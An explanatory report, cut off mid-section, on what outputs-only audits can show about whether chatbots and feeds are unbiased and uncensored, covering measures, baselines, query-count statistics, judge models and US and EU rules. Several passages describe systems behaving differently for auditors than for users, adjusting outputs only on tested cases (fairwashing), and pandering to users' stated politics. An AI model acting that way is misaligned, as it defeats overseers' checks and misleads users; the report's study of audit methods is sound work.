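# Verifying that a model is consistently unbiased and uncensored: what auditors can and cannot establish from outputs alone

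## What is being claimed and what an outside auditor can see

In an outputs-only audit, often called a black-box audit, an auditor sends inputs to an AI system and studies what comes back, without seeing the system's code, logs or weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model computes an answer). Academics, journalists, regulators and government buyers run such audits on chatbots, search engines, social media feeds and hiring tools, often to check a claim that the system is "unbiased" or "uncensored". The provider (the company or body that runs the system) usually knows far more about it than the auditor does and has an interest in a favorable result.

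A language model takes in a text and computes the probability of each word or piece of a word that could come next. A chatbot picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The pick is normally partly random, so the same question can get different answers. A ranking system scores items, such as posts, web pages or job applications, and sorts them by score. In a social media feed, the score typically combines several predictions, such as whether the user will click, reply or keep watching, using weights that the provider chooses. Bias in a ranking can be hard to notice because nothing looks wrong with any single item, and a post ranked so low that almost nobody sees it is still online.

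Slant or suppression can enter at many points between a user's question and the answer. Developers train a language model on a huge body of text, whose gaps and leanings carry over. They then usually train it further on people's ratings of sample answers, which reflect the raters' instructions and tastes. The provider adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before each user's message, and can change every answer on a subject by editing one line of it. Filters block or replace some requests and some answers. If there is a search tool, it retrieves documents for the model to draw on, and a lopsided choice of documents can tilt an answer even if the model alone would have been even-handed. In a feed, slant can also come from the ranking weights and from any rules that push certain items down or leave them out. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing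 AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, a law firm's summary of a draft US contract clause from June 2026, lists much the same sources: training data, later fine-tuning, retrieved references, system prompts and other configuration choices. Together these parts make up the deployed system, and an auditor who has only its outputs sees only their combined effect.

### From a slogan to a testable claim

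"Consistently unbiased and uncensored" combines several claims, and a model can meet one while failing another. A chatbot that declines every political question treats all parties alike, but it is heavily censored. Another might answer every question and still be biased because it always puts the governing party's arguments first and in more detail. "Consistently" adds the claims that repeated runs of the same question agree, that users with different accounts, languages or locations get equivalent treatment, and that last month's result still holds.

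In an audit, bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats people, parties or viewpoints that departs from a stated baseline. Censorship means withholding or altering material that the system could otherwise have supplied, because of the material's subject or viewpoint. The system may openly decline a request (a hard refusal) or give an answer that seems complete but omits, replaces or slants material on a sensitive subject (soft censorship). Almost every provider withholds something, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, so auditors need a list of exceptions before they can test a claim that a model is uncensored.

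A testable claim specifies the property, the range of inputs, the range of users, the period, the tolerance (how large a departure still counts as a pass) and the confidence with which the auditor can state the result. The table applies these to an imaginary chatbot and an imaginary feed, using illustrative numbers.

| Part of the claim | Chatbot | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Rate of hard refusals for the left-leaning and the right-leaning version of the same request | Share of an account's followers who see a post within 24 hours, for government and opposition candidates |
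| Range of inputs | Requests for an explanation or an argument on 300 listed US policy disputes, in English and Spanish | Posts by candidates for the national parliament, matched for format, length and hour of posting |
| Range of users | Adults in the United States on the free app with default settings | Adults in the country who follow at least one candidate |
| Period | January to March 2027 | The six weeks before the election |
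| Tolerance | A difference of at most 2 percentage points | The lower share is at least 90% of the higher |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |

Here, 95% confidence means that if a system exceeds the tolerance, the auditor's procedure has at most a one in twenty chance of passing it. The tolerance cannot sensibly be zero, because a partly random system produces small differences by chance and no finite test could confirm that the difference is exactly zero.

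Once the blanks are filled in, the claim is much narrower than the slogan. The chatbot claim above does not cover French, the paid version, the month of April, or slant in the answers that the chatbot does give. It is also a claim about an average, so opposite biases can cancel out. Suppose the chatbot refuses the right-leaning request 10 percentage points more often on gun laws and the left-leaning one 10 points more often on abortion. With equal numbers of requests on each topic, the overall difference is zero, but users who ask about either topic still meet a large bias. A provider that promises fair treatment for every user therefore needs a tolerance for each topic and each group of users, as well as one for the total.

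Official wording tends to leave parts of the claim unspecified. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers, contains a clause under which an AI system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The clause names a property, limits the inputs to those in which the user has not explicitly asked for a particular perspective, and by default requires the contractor to re-verify compliance every year. It sets no tolerance or confidence level, so the contractor and the department could look at the same 3-point difference in refusals and disagree about whether it is a breach.

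### Two measures of unequal outcomes

Where a system hands out something favourable (an interview, a loan, an answer), auditors often compare rates between two groups. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the rates:

gap = | rate for group A − rate for group B |

If a hiring tool invites 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women to interview, the gap is 15 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio, which divides the lower rate by the higher, is 35/50, or 0.70. This is below the 80% threshold that US federal agencies adopted in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection as a rule of thumb for when a difference deserves scrutiny. Passing or failing this threshold does not prove that a tool is fair or discriminatory.

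The gap and the ratio can lead to different verdicts. A tool that invites 90 of 100 men and 75 of 100 women has the same 15-point gap, but its ratio is 0.83 and it passes. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a chatbot answers 98% of requests about one party and 96% of requests about its rival. The ratio is 0.98 if the auditor counts answers, which suggests nearly equal treatment, but 0.50 if the auditor counts refusals (2% and 4%), which suggests a large disparity. The gap is 2 points either way. An auditor who picks the measure after seeing the data can often get the verdict they want, so there is good reason to specify the measure in the claim beforehand.

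### The choice of baseline

Both measures treat equal rates as the ideal, but for political content that is a contested standard and one of several. An auditor can require equal treatment, so that both sides of a dispute get the same space, tone and willingness to help. An auditor can instead require that each position get weight in proportion to the evidence for it, or that the spread of views in the answers match the spread in the population.

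An answer about the cause of recent global warming might give 95% of its space to human activity in a country where 65% of adults accept that explanation. The answer is about right by the evidence baseline, badly lopsided by equal treatment, and lopsided, though less so, by public opinion. Auditors using different baselines would disagree about the answer even if they all read it correctly and counted accurately, so running more queries would not bring them closer to agreement.

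Which baseline fits depends partly on the question. For whether capital punishment is just, evidence settles only some of the sub-questions, such as whether it deters crime, and equal treatment looks like the natural default. Public opinion differs between countries and shifts over time, so a system judged against it can become biased without changing. For feeds, equal reach for every post, reach in proportion to an account's followers, and chronological order are all defensible baselines, and a party with few but very active supporters will receive different amounts of exposure under each.

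US procurement policy contains two of these baselines at once. As director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, Vought (2025) set out the agencies' rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. One of the two principles, "truth-seeking", is close to the evidence baseline, and the other, "ideological neutrality", is closer to equal treatment. Vought noted that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, but gave no rule for the harder case in which the evidence favours a claim that one party makes and the other denies. The Energy Department's definition of bias, "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes", does not settle this either, because judging "unfairness" already requires a baseline.

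### Finding a difference and ruling one out

Once the claim has a measure and a baseline, it is much easier to disprove than to prove. An auditor can show that a system treats two sides differently with one pair of requests that differ only in the side, repeated enough times to rule out chance. Proving that it never does so would require testing every input. A request of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^94 forms. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and the number of cases grows further with the user's location, language and earlier conversations, and with the date. A system that slants its answers only for users in one town, or only when a certain name appears with a certain year, passes every test that leaves out that condition.

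Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can yield a guarantee about a black-box system. Auditors do make such assumptions. If the test inputs are drawn at random from the range the claim covers, the system stays the same over the period, and it treats the auditor like any other user, then a finite sample supports a statement about average behaviour within that range. Even then, the sample cannot show that there is no bias anywhere. The last two assumptions also depend on the provider's conduct, which the sampled outputs cannot fully verify.

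A difference in outputs is also not enough to show bias, let alone a policy of bias. Suppose a chatbot writes a flattering poem about one politician in 50 tries out of 50 and about a rival in 3 out of 50. The outputs alone establish this difference practically beyond doubt. Whether it is bias depends on the baseline and on other possible explanations. The second politician might share a name with a convicted murderer, or the provider might have a rule against praising anyone under indictment and apply it to all parties alike. An auditor can test some of these explanations with further prompts, for example by swapping in other politicians under indictment.

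An auditor usually cannot tell from outputs alone whether anyone intended the difference, because a leaning in the training text, a badly tuned filter and a deliberate instruction can all produce the same refusals. If the model refuses in identical words every time and on only one subject, somebody probably wrote a rule, but this is at best a hint. The provider's records offer firmer evidence. Casper and colleagues note that datasets and training details can help trace a problem to deliberate choices, and that internal evaluation reports give insight into how the developer responded to a finding.

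Whether bias is intentional matters legally. Under Vought's memo, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. An audit of outputs alone can show that a model leans, but it can hardly show that the developer intended this, as a breach would require. The Energy Department's clause covers both outputs and intent. An auditor can test whether default responses promote or disadvantage a party, but mostly cannot test whether they "intentionally embed partisan framing".

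### What more access would add

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading models rested, as far as the public knew, on queries and a few published documents. They distinguished several levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor designs inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the weights and internal activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer) and can retrain the model slightly to see what behavior this reveals. What they call outside-the-box access covers the model's code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results.

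They argue for more access on several grounds. An auditor who sees only outputs must guess which inputs to try, and biases in those guesses carry over into the findings. The auditor also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it, and so cannot tell which one caused a refusal. A system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the outputs on just the tested cases. Showing an auditor compliant behaviour that users do not get is called fairwashing. With the weights, an auditor can compute which changes to an input would most alter the answer instead of guessing.

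One of their examples, which is close to political bias, is a chatbot that panders by giving one answer to a user who mentions being conservative and another to a user who mentions being liberal. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect examples and look for pandering in them. An auditor with access to the activations can also train a small classifier to read the user's stated politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier can do this, the model lacks the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence than any number of similar answers. But a capable model that has just read "as a conservative" will almost certainly represent that somewhere in its activations. The classifier will therefore probably succeed, which shows that the model could pander but not whether it does.

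Google argued in 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. "Always" seems too strong, but the argument has some merit. Outputs are what reach users. A trained model's source code reveals little about its political leanings, and its weights are only part of a deployed system that also includes the system prompt, the filters and the search tool. Casper and colleagues also concede that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models. White-box access in 2024 was therefore a better way to look for problems, but only potentially a way to rule them out.

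Code and logs can provide information that weights don't. Configuration files can reveal a rule that demotes certain accounts, which an outsider could otherwise only infer from thousands of observations. Logs can show which version of a system served which users on which day, which helps an auditor check the claim of consistency. But the provider controls all of this material, so an auditor needs a way to verify that it is genuine and complete. An outputs-only audit has the great practical advantage that it often needs nobody's permission.

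Providers usually object that deeper access risks leaking trade secrets. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues suggest research interfaces that run an auditor's tests without releasing the weights, secure rooms on the provider's premises, and confidentiality duties like those that already bind financial auditors. The secure rooms follow a similar principle to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. A later proposal is to use cryptographic proofs, which can establish certain facts about a hidden model without revealing it.

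### Who demands verification

In the United States, the demand comes from the government as a customer. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set the two principles, and Vought's memo of 11 December 2025 turned them into purchasing rules, with an exemption for national security systems. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts for language models and must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summary documentation, user guidance and a channel for complaints. For more sensitive uses, they may also ask about system prompts, filters, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Most of this information comes from the vendor, so an agency that relies on it is largely trusting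 the vendor's account. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

Departments have since taken different approaches. The Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October 2026 and told its buyers that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, softened its language. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's clause, effective 19 October 2026, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers. The clause also lets the government run its own automated assessments for bias, which are in effect outputs-only audits. According to Jenner & Block, the June draft had allowed such tests without warning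 and on undisclosed benchmarks. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the outputs, a duty that makes sense only if they measure bias before and after each change.

The European Union regulates providers directly. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks they create, including "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (reprinted in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*), and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. It does not require platforms to be politically neutral. Each provider must hire an independent auditor to check compliance at least once a year, and the auditor has a right of access to data and premises that outside researchers lack. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine.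 Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this brings its search function, which has 159.1 million users, under the audit and data-access duties. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that it was the first chatbot to be designated and that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply.

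Privileged access has not so far made these audits thorough. Nineteen providers published the first round of reports at the end of 2024, and the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the auditors for appearing reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks seriously, especially those from recommender systems. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* attributes the weakness to missing standards, which make results depend on which firm does the audit and how it defines the key terms. The slogan "unbiased and uncensored" also leaves both of these unspecified.

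The EU's AI Act addresses bias through a list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples, so parity measures matter more here than any political baseline, and the Act mostly doesn't cover the political slant of a general chatbot. For most listed uses, the Act as passed in 2024 lets providers assess their own conformity. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which also reports that most of the technical standards are still in development. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment also permits providers and deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data to detect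 and correct bias. This removes one obstacle to computing a parity gap by ethnicity or religion from real records. An outside auditor, who is neither provider nor deployer, will usually still have to use invented applicants.

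## How many queries are needed and what a clean result shows

The calculations below assume an honest provider, whose system does not change during the audit or treat the auditor differently from other users. A provider who adapts to the test can make the calculations worthless. If the provider is honest, what the auditor can conclude depends on how many queries they send, how they choose them and how small a bias they want to detect.

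### When no query fails

An auditor draws 1,000 queries at random from those that users send and finds no censored answer. If the true rate of censorship is p, each query has a probability of 1 − p of getting an uncensored answer, and n independent queries all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

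(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n randomly chosen queries all come back clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that the censorship rate is below about 3/n. With 1,000 clean queries, that limit is 0.3%. A chatbot that gives a billion answers a day could censor 3 million of them and still have a 5% chance of passing this audit. To bring the limit down to 1,000 answers a day, the auditor would need 3 million clean queries. The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero.

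The usual formula for the standard error of a rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when the auditor plugs in an observed rate of zero, which would make even 20 clean queries look conclusive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue more generally that error bars based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

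The rule of three also assumes that the auditor recognises every censored answer, which is reasonable for hard refusals but not for soft censorship. If the scoring method catches only 60% of censored answers, the upper limit rises from 0.3% to 0.5% (0.3% divided by 0.6).

A clean result on 520 queries is good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of such evidence by comparing a given failure rate with half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so someone who started with even odds should end up at about 56 to 44 in favor of the lower rate.

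### Rare triggers

Suppose a system censors only answers about one local scandal, which comes up in one query in a million. The probability that 10,000 random queries include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If one query in a million contains the trigger, about 99% of audits that sample 10,000 queries at random will come back clean, although at a billion queries a day the trigger affects about 1,000 answers daily. An auditor needs about 3 million queries for a 95% chance of meeting it even once. A sample of n queries also can't show how rare a behaviour is if its rate is below about 1/n. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, the observed rate is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

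Developers have the same problem with dangerous answers, since they test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by estimating the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They can run the query many times or, with less computation, use the model's own output probabilities, which an outside auditor often cannot see. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set to the highest expected in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

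This helps if the risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. That is probably not true of a filter that reacts to a single name. Queries without the name are no more likely than usual to fail, so auditors have nothing to extrapolate from. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) seems to have a similar limit. It approaches a rare behaviour through thresholds of rising severity. About a tenth of the cases that exceed one threshold also exceed the next, so six steps reach one in a million. This suits the overlong and repetitive answers in the paper's experiments, which come in degrees, but an all-or-nothing trigger has no intermediate levels.

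### Comparing two refusal rates

Claims about bias usually concern a difference between two rates, and here a modest audit can achieve a lot if the difference is large. Suppose a chatbot refuses 34% of requests about one government and 14% of matching requests about another (real censorship audits have found gaps of this size). The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting this gap (the power). The number of queries per group is

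n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two rates, m is their average, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For 34% and 14%, the top of the fraction is about 2.81 and the bottom is 0.04, so the auditor needs about 71 queries per group. For 34% and 32%, the top is about 3.47 but the bottom shrinks to 0.0004, and the auditor needs about 8,700. A gap one tenth the size takes over a hundred times as many queries.

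An audit that is too small will often find "no significant difference", which providers may be tempted to present as equal treatment. If the chatbot refuses 7 of 20 requests about one government and 3 of 20 about the other, the difference is not significant. But the usual 95% interval for that difference runs from −6 to +46 percentage points (and is probably too narrow, for the reason Bowyer and colleagues give), so the data are compatible with both equal treatment and a very large bias.

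To support a claim of equality, the auditor has to reverse the burden of proof. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest difference that matters in advance and then running two one-sided tests. With a tolerance of 2 points, one test has to reject the hypothesis that the first rate is at least 2 points higher, and the other the hypothesis that it is at least 2 points lower. Only if both succeed does the system pass. For two rates near 14% the number of queries per group is

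n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 / 0.02² ≈ 5,200

Here 1.645 limits the chance of passing a system with a 2-point gap to 5%, and 1.28 gives a system with no gap an 80% chance of passing. To pass, a system's observed rates must be within about 0.9 points of each other. If the true gap is 1 point, which the tolerance allows, the auditor needs about 15,000 queries per group to give the system the same 80% chance of passing.

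A difference test and an equivalence test can both give positive results on the same data. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations*, a paper on equivalence testing, stresses that the two follow different logic and do not exclude each other. With 100,000 queries per group, refusal rates of 14.0% and 14.5% differ significantly and are also equivalent within 2 percentage points. A critic could report only the significant difference, and a provider only the equivalence.

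### Repeated and templated prompts

These figures count independent queries, and auditors usually have fewer of those than answers. They typically write a template, fill in different names and run each version several times. If a chatbot refuses a question about a massacre, it will probably also refuse a reworded version, so the second refusal adds little information.

The standard correction divides the number of answers by a design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) sets out for language models:

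design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × r

Here k is the number of answers per topic and r is the within-topic correlation, the share of all variation in the answers that comes from differences between topics. If an auditor collects 1,000 answers, 20 on each of 50 topics, and r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the answers are equivalent to about 150 independent ones. If all 1,000 are clean, the rule of three gives a limit of roughly 2%, compared with 0.3% if the answers were independent. Further runs on the same topics barely help, because answers from 50 topics can never be equivalent to more than 50/0.3, or about 167, independent ones. Spreading the same 1,000 answers over 500 topics would make them equivalent to about 770.

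Corrections this large are common. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, which carried as much information as about 1,716 independent responses. Its published error bars were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3, though every main effect kept its direction after the correction. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 answers to 120 prompts were equivalent to 407 independent answers. The largest correction of the three was for *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice with about 45 questions generated from each underlying rule. The correlation within each rule was about 0.9, and correcting for it raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. None of the four closest comparisons among the top models remained statistically significant.

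Repeated scores of the same answer are also not independent. Auditors often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers, and may have it score each answer several times. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

### Randomness between runs and differences between prompts

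Repeated runs do have a use, because an audit result varies for two separate reasons. The chatbot may answer the same prompt differently on each run, and another sample of prompts would have given another average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of the average over n prompts as

variance = (variance between prompts + variance between runs / K) / n

where K is the number of runs per prompt. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where the probability of success on a question is spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one run to two cuts the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. To keep the auditor from mistaking runs for new evidence, the simplest approach is to average them for each prompt and then treat the prompt as the unit. The researchers behind *GYROval*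 (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, did this with 225 scenarios. Counting every run separately would have given them 6,750 observations and error bars about 5.5 times too small.

Differences between prompts add uncertainty only if the claim extends beyond the prompts tested. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that for a fixed set of questions, the only relevant noise is the randomness between runs. The imaginary chatbot claim from earlier covers 300 listed policy disputes, so an auditor can test them all without risking an unlucky selection. But users can word a request about each dispute in more ways than an auditor can test, so the auditor still has to sample the wordings.

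Paired prompts, identical except for the political side, remove much of the variation between topics. A chatbot may often refuse both left-leaning and right-leaning requests about abortion, and subtracting one result from the other cancels this shared tendency to refuse. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves, and the equivalence test above needs about 2,600 pairs instead of 5,200 queries per group. Wang found in comparisons between models that, after pairing, the randomness between runs was typically larger than the remaining differences between questions, so extra runs help more in a paired design. Pairing does not cancel a lean that varies by topic, so the auditor still needs many topics.

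Some auditors set the model's temperature to zero to remove the randomness from its word choices. Miller advises against this unless the auditor wants to study the model at that setting. A chatbot that refuses a request in 40% of normal runs may answer it every time at temperature zero, and the audit would then miss refusals that users regularly see.

### Sampling real use or searching for bias

A random sample of real queries lets an auditor estimate what users typically get, but most of those queries are about everyday subjects such as recipes and homework. Suppose politically sensitive requests make up 1% of use and the system censors 10% of them. In 10,000 random queries, the auditor can expect about 100 sensitive requests and 10 censored answers. If the auditor instead sends 5,000 sensitive requests, they can expect about 500 censored answers, which is enough to study which subjects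 are affected.

The raw rate in the second sample, 5%, doesn't measure the rate in typical use, but the auditor can reweight the results by how common each kind of request is among real users: 1% × 10% + 99% × 0% = 0.1%. This only works if the auditor knows those shares, and outsiders seldom do. Reweighting also can't account for any kind of request that the sample leaves out.

An auditor who follows up on whatever looks suspicious finds failures faster but has a harder time estimating how common they are. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such a search can prove. They count a system as failing if its average score falls below a threshold on any subgroup of queries that makes up more than a minimum share of use. In a simulation, an auditor who knew where to look could prove a failure with 15 to 25 observations.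 But auditors with weaker, pre-planned strategies often passed systems that had a planted fault. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass certifies the system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing subgroup. Even then, the guarantee covers only subgroups above the minimum share, which was 5% in their experiments, so the one-in-a-million trigger falls far outside it.

Targeting queries can also reduce the number needed for an estimate. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train two stand-in models that both fit the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest. They then query the real system on the inputs where the stand-ins disagree most. On a hate speech detector in which the researchers had planted a severe bias, this took 144 queries to estimate the gap in accuracy between groups to within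 0.02, against 5,956 for conventional sampling. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, the reduction was smaller, from 1,748 queries to 340. The method also needs a large pool of inputs with known correct answers, which hardly exists for political questions.

### Testing many topics at once

An auditor who tests 20 topics at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm on a fair system (1 − 0.95^20). With 300 topics, a false alarm is almost certain, and about 15 topics will look biased by chance. Publishing only those 15 would make even a fair system look biased.

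The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 300 topics, each test has to meet a level of 0.05/300, or about 0.017%. Detecting a gap of 34% against 14% then takes about 192 queries per group instead of 71. With two groups and 300 topics, the total is about 115,000 queries.

Certifying that every topic is within tolerance is harder still, because a fair system has to pass all 300 tests. With 5,200 queries per group on each topic, it has an 80% chance of passing each test, so it would fail about 60 of them on average. To give it an 80% chance of passing all 300, the auditor needs about 15,000 queries per group on each topic, or roughly 9 million in total. The risk of wrongly passing a biased system does not grow with the number of topics, because a system that is biased on one topic must still pass the test for that topic. These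 figures assume refusal rates near 14% and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, and they still ignore differences between users.

### Monitoring without a fixed end

The tests so far assume that the auditor fixes the number of queries in advance and checks the result once. An auditor who monitors a chatbot all year will want to check the results every week and raise an alarm as soon as the evidence suffices. With an ordinary test, repeated checks raise the false alarm rate because each one is another chance for a fluke. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level produce a false alarm in about 19% of audits of a fair system, and checking indefinitely eventually produces one.

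*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) solves this with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system is unfair. In each round, the auditor sends one left-leaning and one right-leaning request. Suppose the gambler bets half her money that the right-leaning request will fare worse. Her wealth grows by half if the chatbot refuses only that request, falls by half if it refuses only the left-leaning one, and stays the same if it treats both alike. When the refusal rates are equal, her expected gain is zero in every round, so by Ville's inequality the chance that her wealth *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every round, and stop and report bias at $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

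With refusal rates of 34% and 14%, the gambler would reach $20 after about 55 pairs if she knew the right bet from the start and her wealth grew at its average rate. In practice she has to learn the bet from earlier rounds, which takes longer. The expected number of rounds grows roughly with 1/gap², much as in the fixed-size test. If the auditor allows a tolerance, the number of rounds depends on how far the gap exceeds it, so a 3-point gap with a 2-point tolerance is about as hard to detect as a 1-point gap with none.

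Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. The conventional tests raised far too many false alarms unless they were corrected for repeated testing, and the corrected versions were usually slower than the betting test. The betting test can also handle a system that starts out fair and becomes unfair later, and *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to changes in a model's behaviour. But detection isn't guaranteed if the gap closes again, so a bias that lasts only for the week before an election may go undetected.

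An auditor testing many topics can run one gambler on each and combine their winnings. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of doing so. With 20 topics, the Bonferroni rule waits until one gambler has $400. If all 20 have $1.50, none is close to $400, but the product of their winnings is over $3,000, far above the $20 needed when multiplying. Multiplying works well when the model is slightly biased on many topics. If it is biased on only one, losses on the others outweigh the gain, so averaging is better. The paper proposes a test that balances the two. An alarm from any of these combined tests shows that the model is biased on at least one topic, but not which one.

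Failing to find bias does not prove that a system is fair, so continuous monitoring needs a separate rule for passing it. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use a test that can end in a pass, a violation or no verdict. They tried it on simple models that predict people's incomes, allowing a gap of up to 5 points between men and women and a budget of up to 4,000 queries. Gaps of about 17 points took around 200 queries on average to detect. Gaps of about 9 points took around 2,400, and 25% to 30% of those audits ended without a verdict. When they looked only at people who actually had high incomes, where the gaps were about 8 points and the pool of test cases was smaller, 70% to 80% of audits ended without a verdict.

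## Testing a language model for political bias

All of these calculations require a score for every answer, and scoring is the hard part of testing for political bias. Refusals are fairly easy to count, but deciding whether two essays on gun control make their cases equally well takes judgement. An audit may produce thousands of essays, so auditors now mostly leave the scoring to a judge model.

### Building the test

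The auditor starts with a list of topics and a list of tasks. Topics can come from party platforms, parliamentary votes or polls on what voters care about. The choice of topics affects the result, because a model may lean left on taxes and right on crime. So does the choice of tasks, because a model that explains both sides of a dispute fairly might still write good jokes about only one side.

For each topic and task, the auditor writes paired prompts. One might ask for a persuasive essay for a higher minimum wage and the other for one against it. The two should match in length, tone and difficulty, and it helps if people from each side confirm that they might make the request written for them. The auditor can also add control pairs, in which both requests take the same side in slightly different words. If the judge prefers one answer in 6% of control pairs and 9% of real pairs, politics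 accounts for only about 3 of the 9 percentage points.

The auditor then collects several answers to each prompt, removes anything that identifies the model, shuffles the answers and has the judge score them blind. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) used two judge models from different companies to place each answer on a seven-point scale, from −3 for the strongest slant towards the Democrats to +3 for the strongest slant towards the Republicans. The judges had no information about whether ChatGPT had drawn on its memory of the user, and that memory did affect the slant. Human raters of different political views should also score part of the sample, so that the auditor can estimate how often the judge is wrong. The auditor reports a margin of error calculated with the topic, not the single answer, as the unit.

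### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, which combine 150 topics in US politics with 9 types of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and requests to evaluate evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models, gave the responses three scores.

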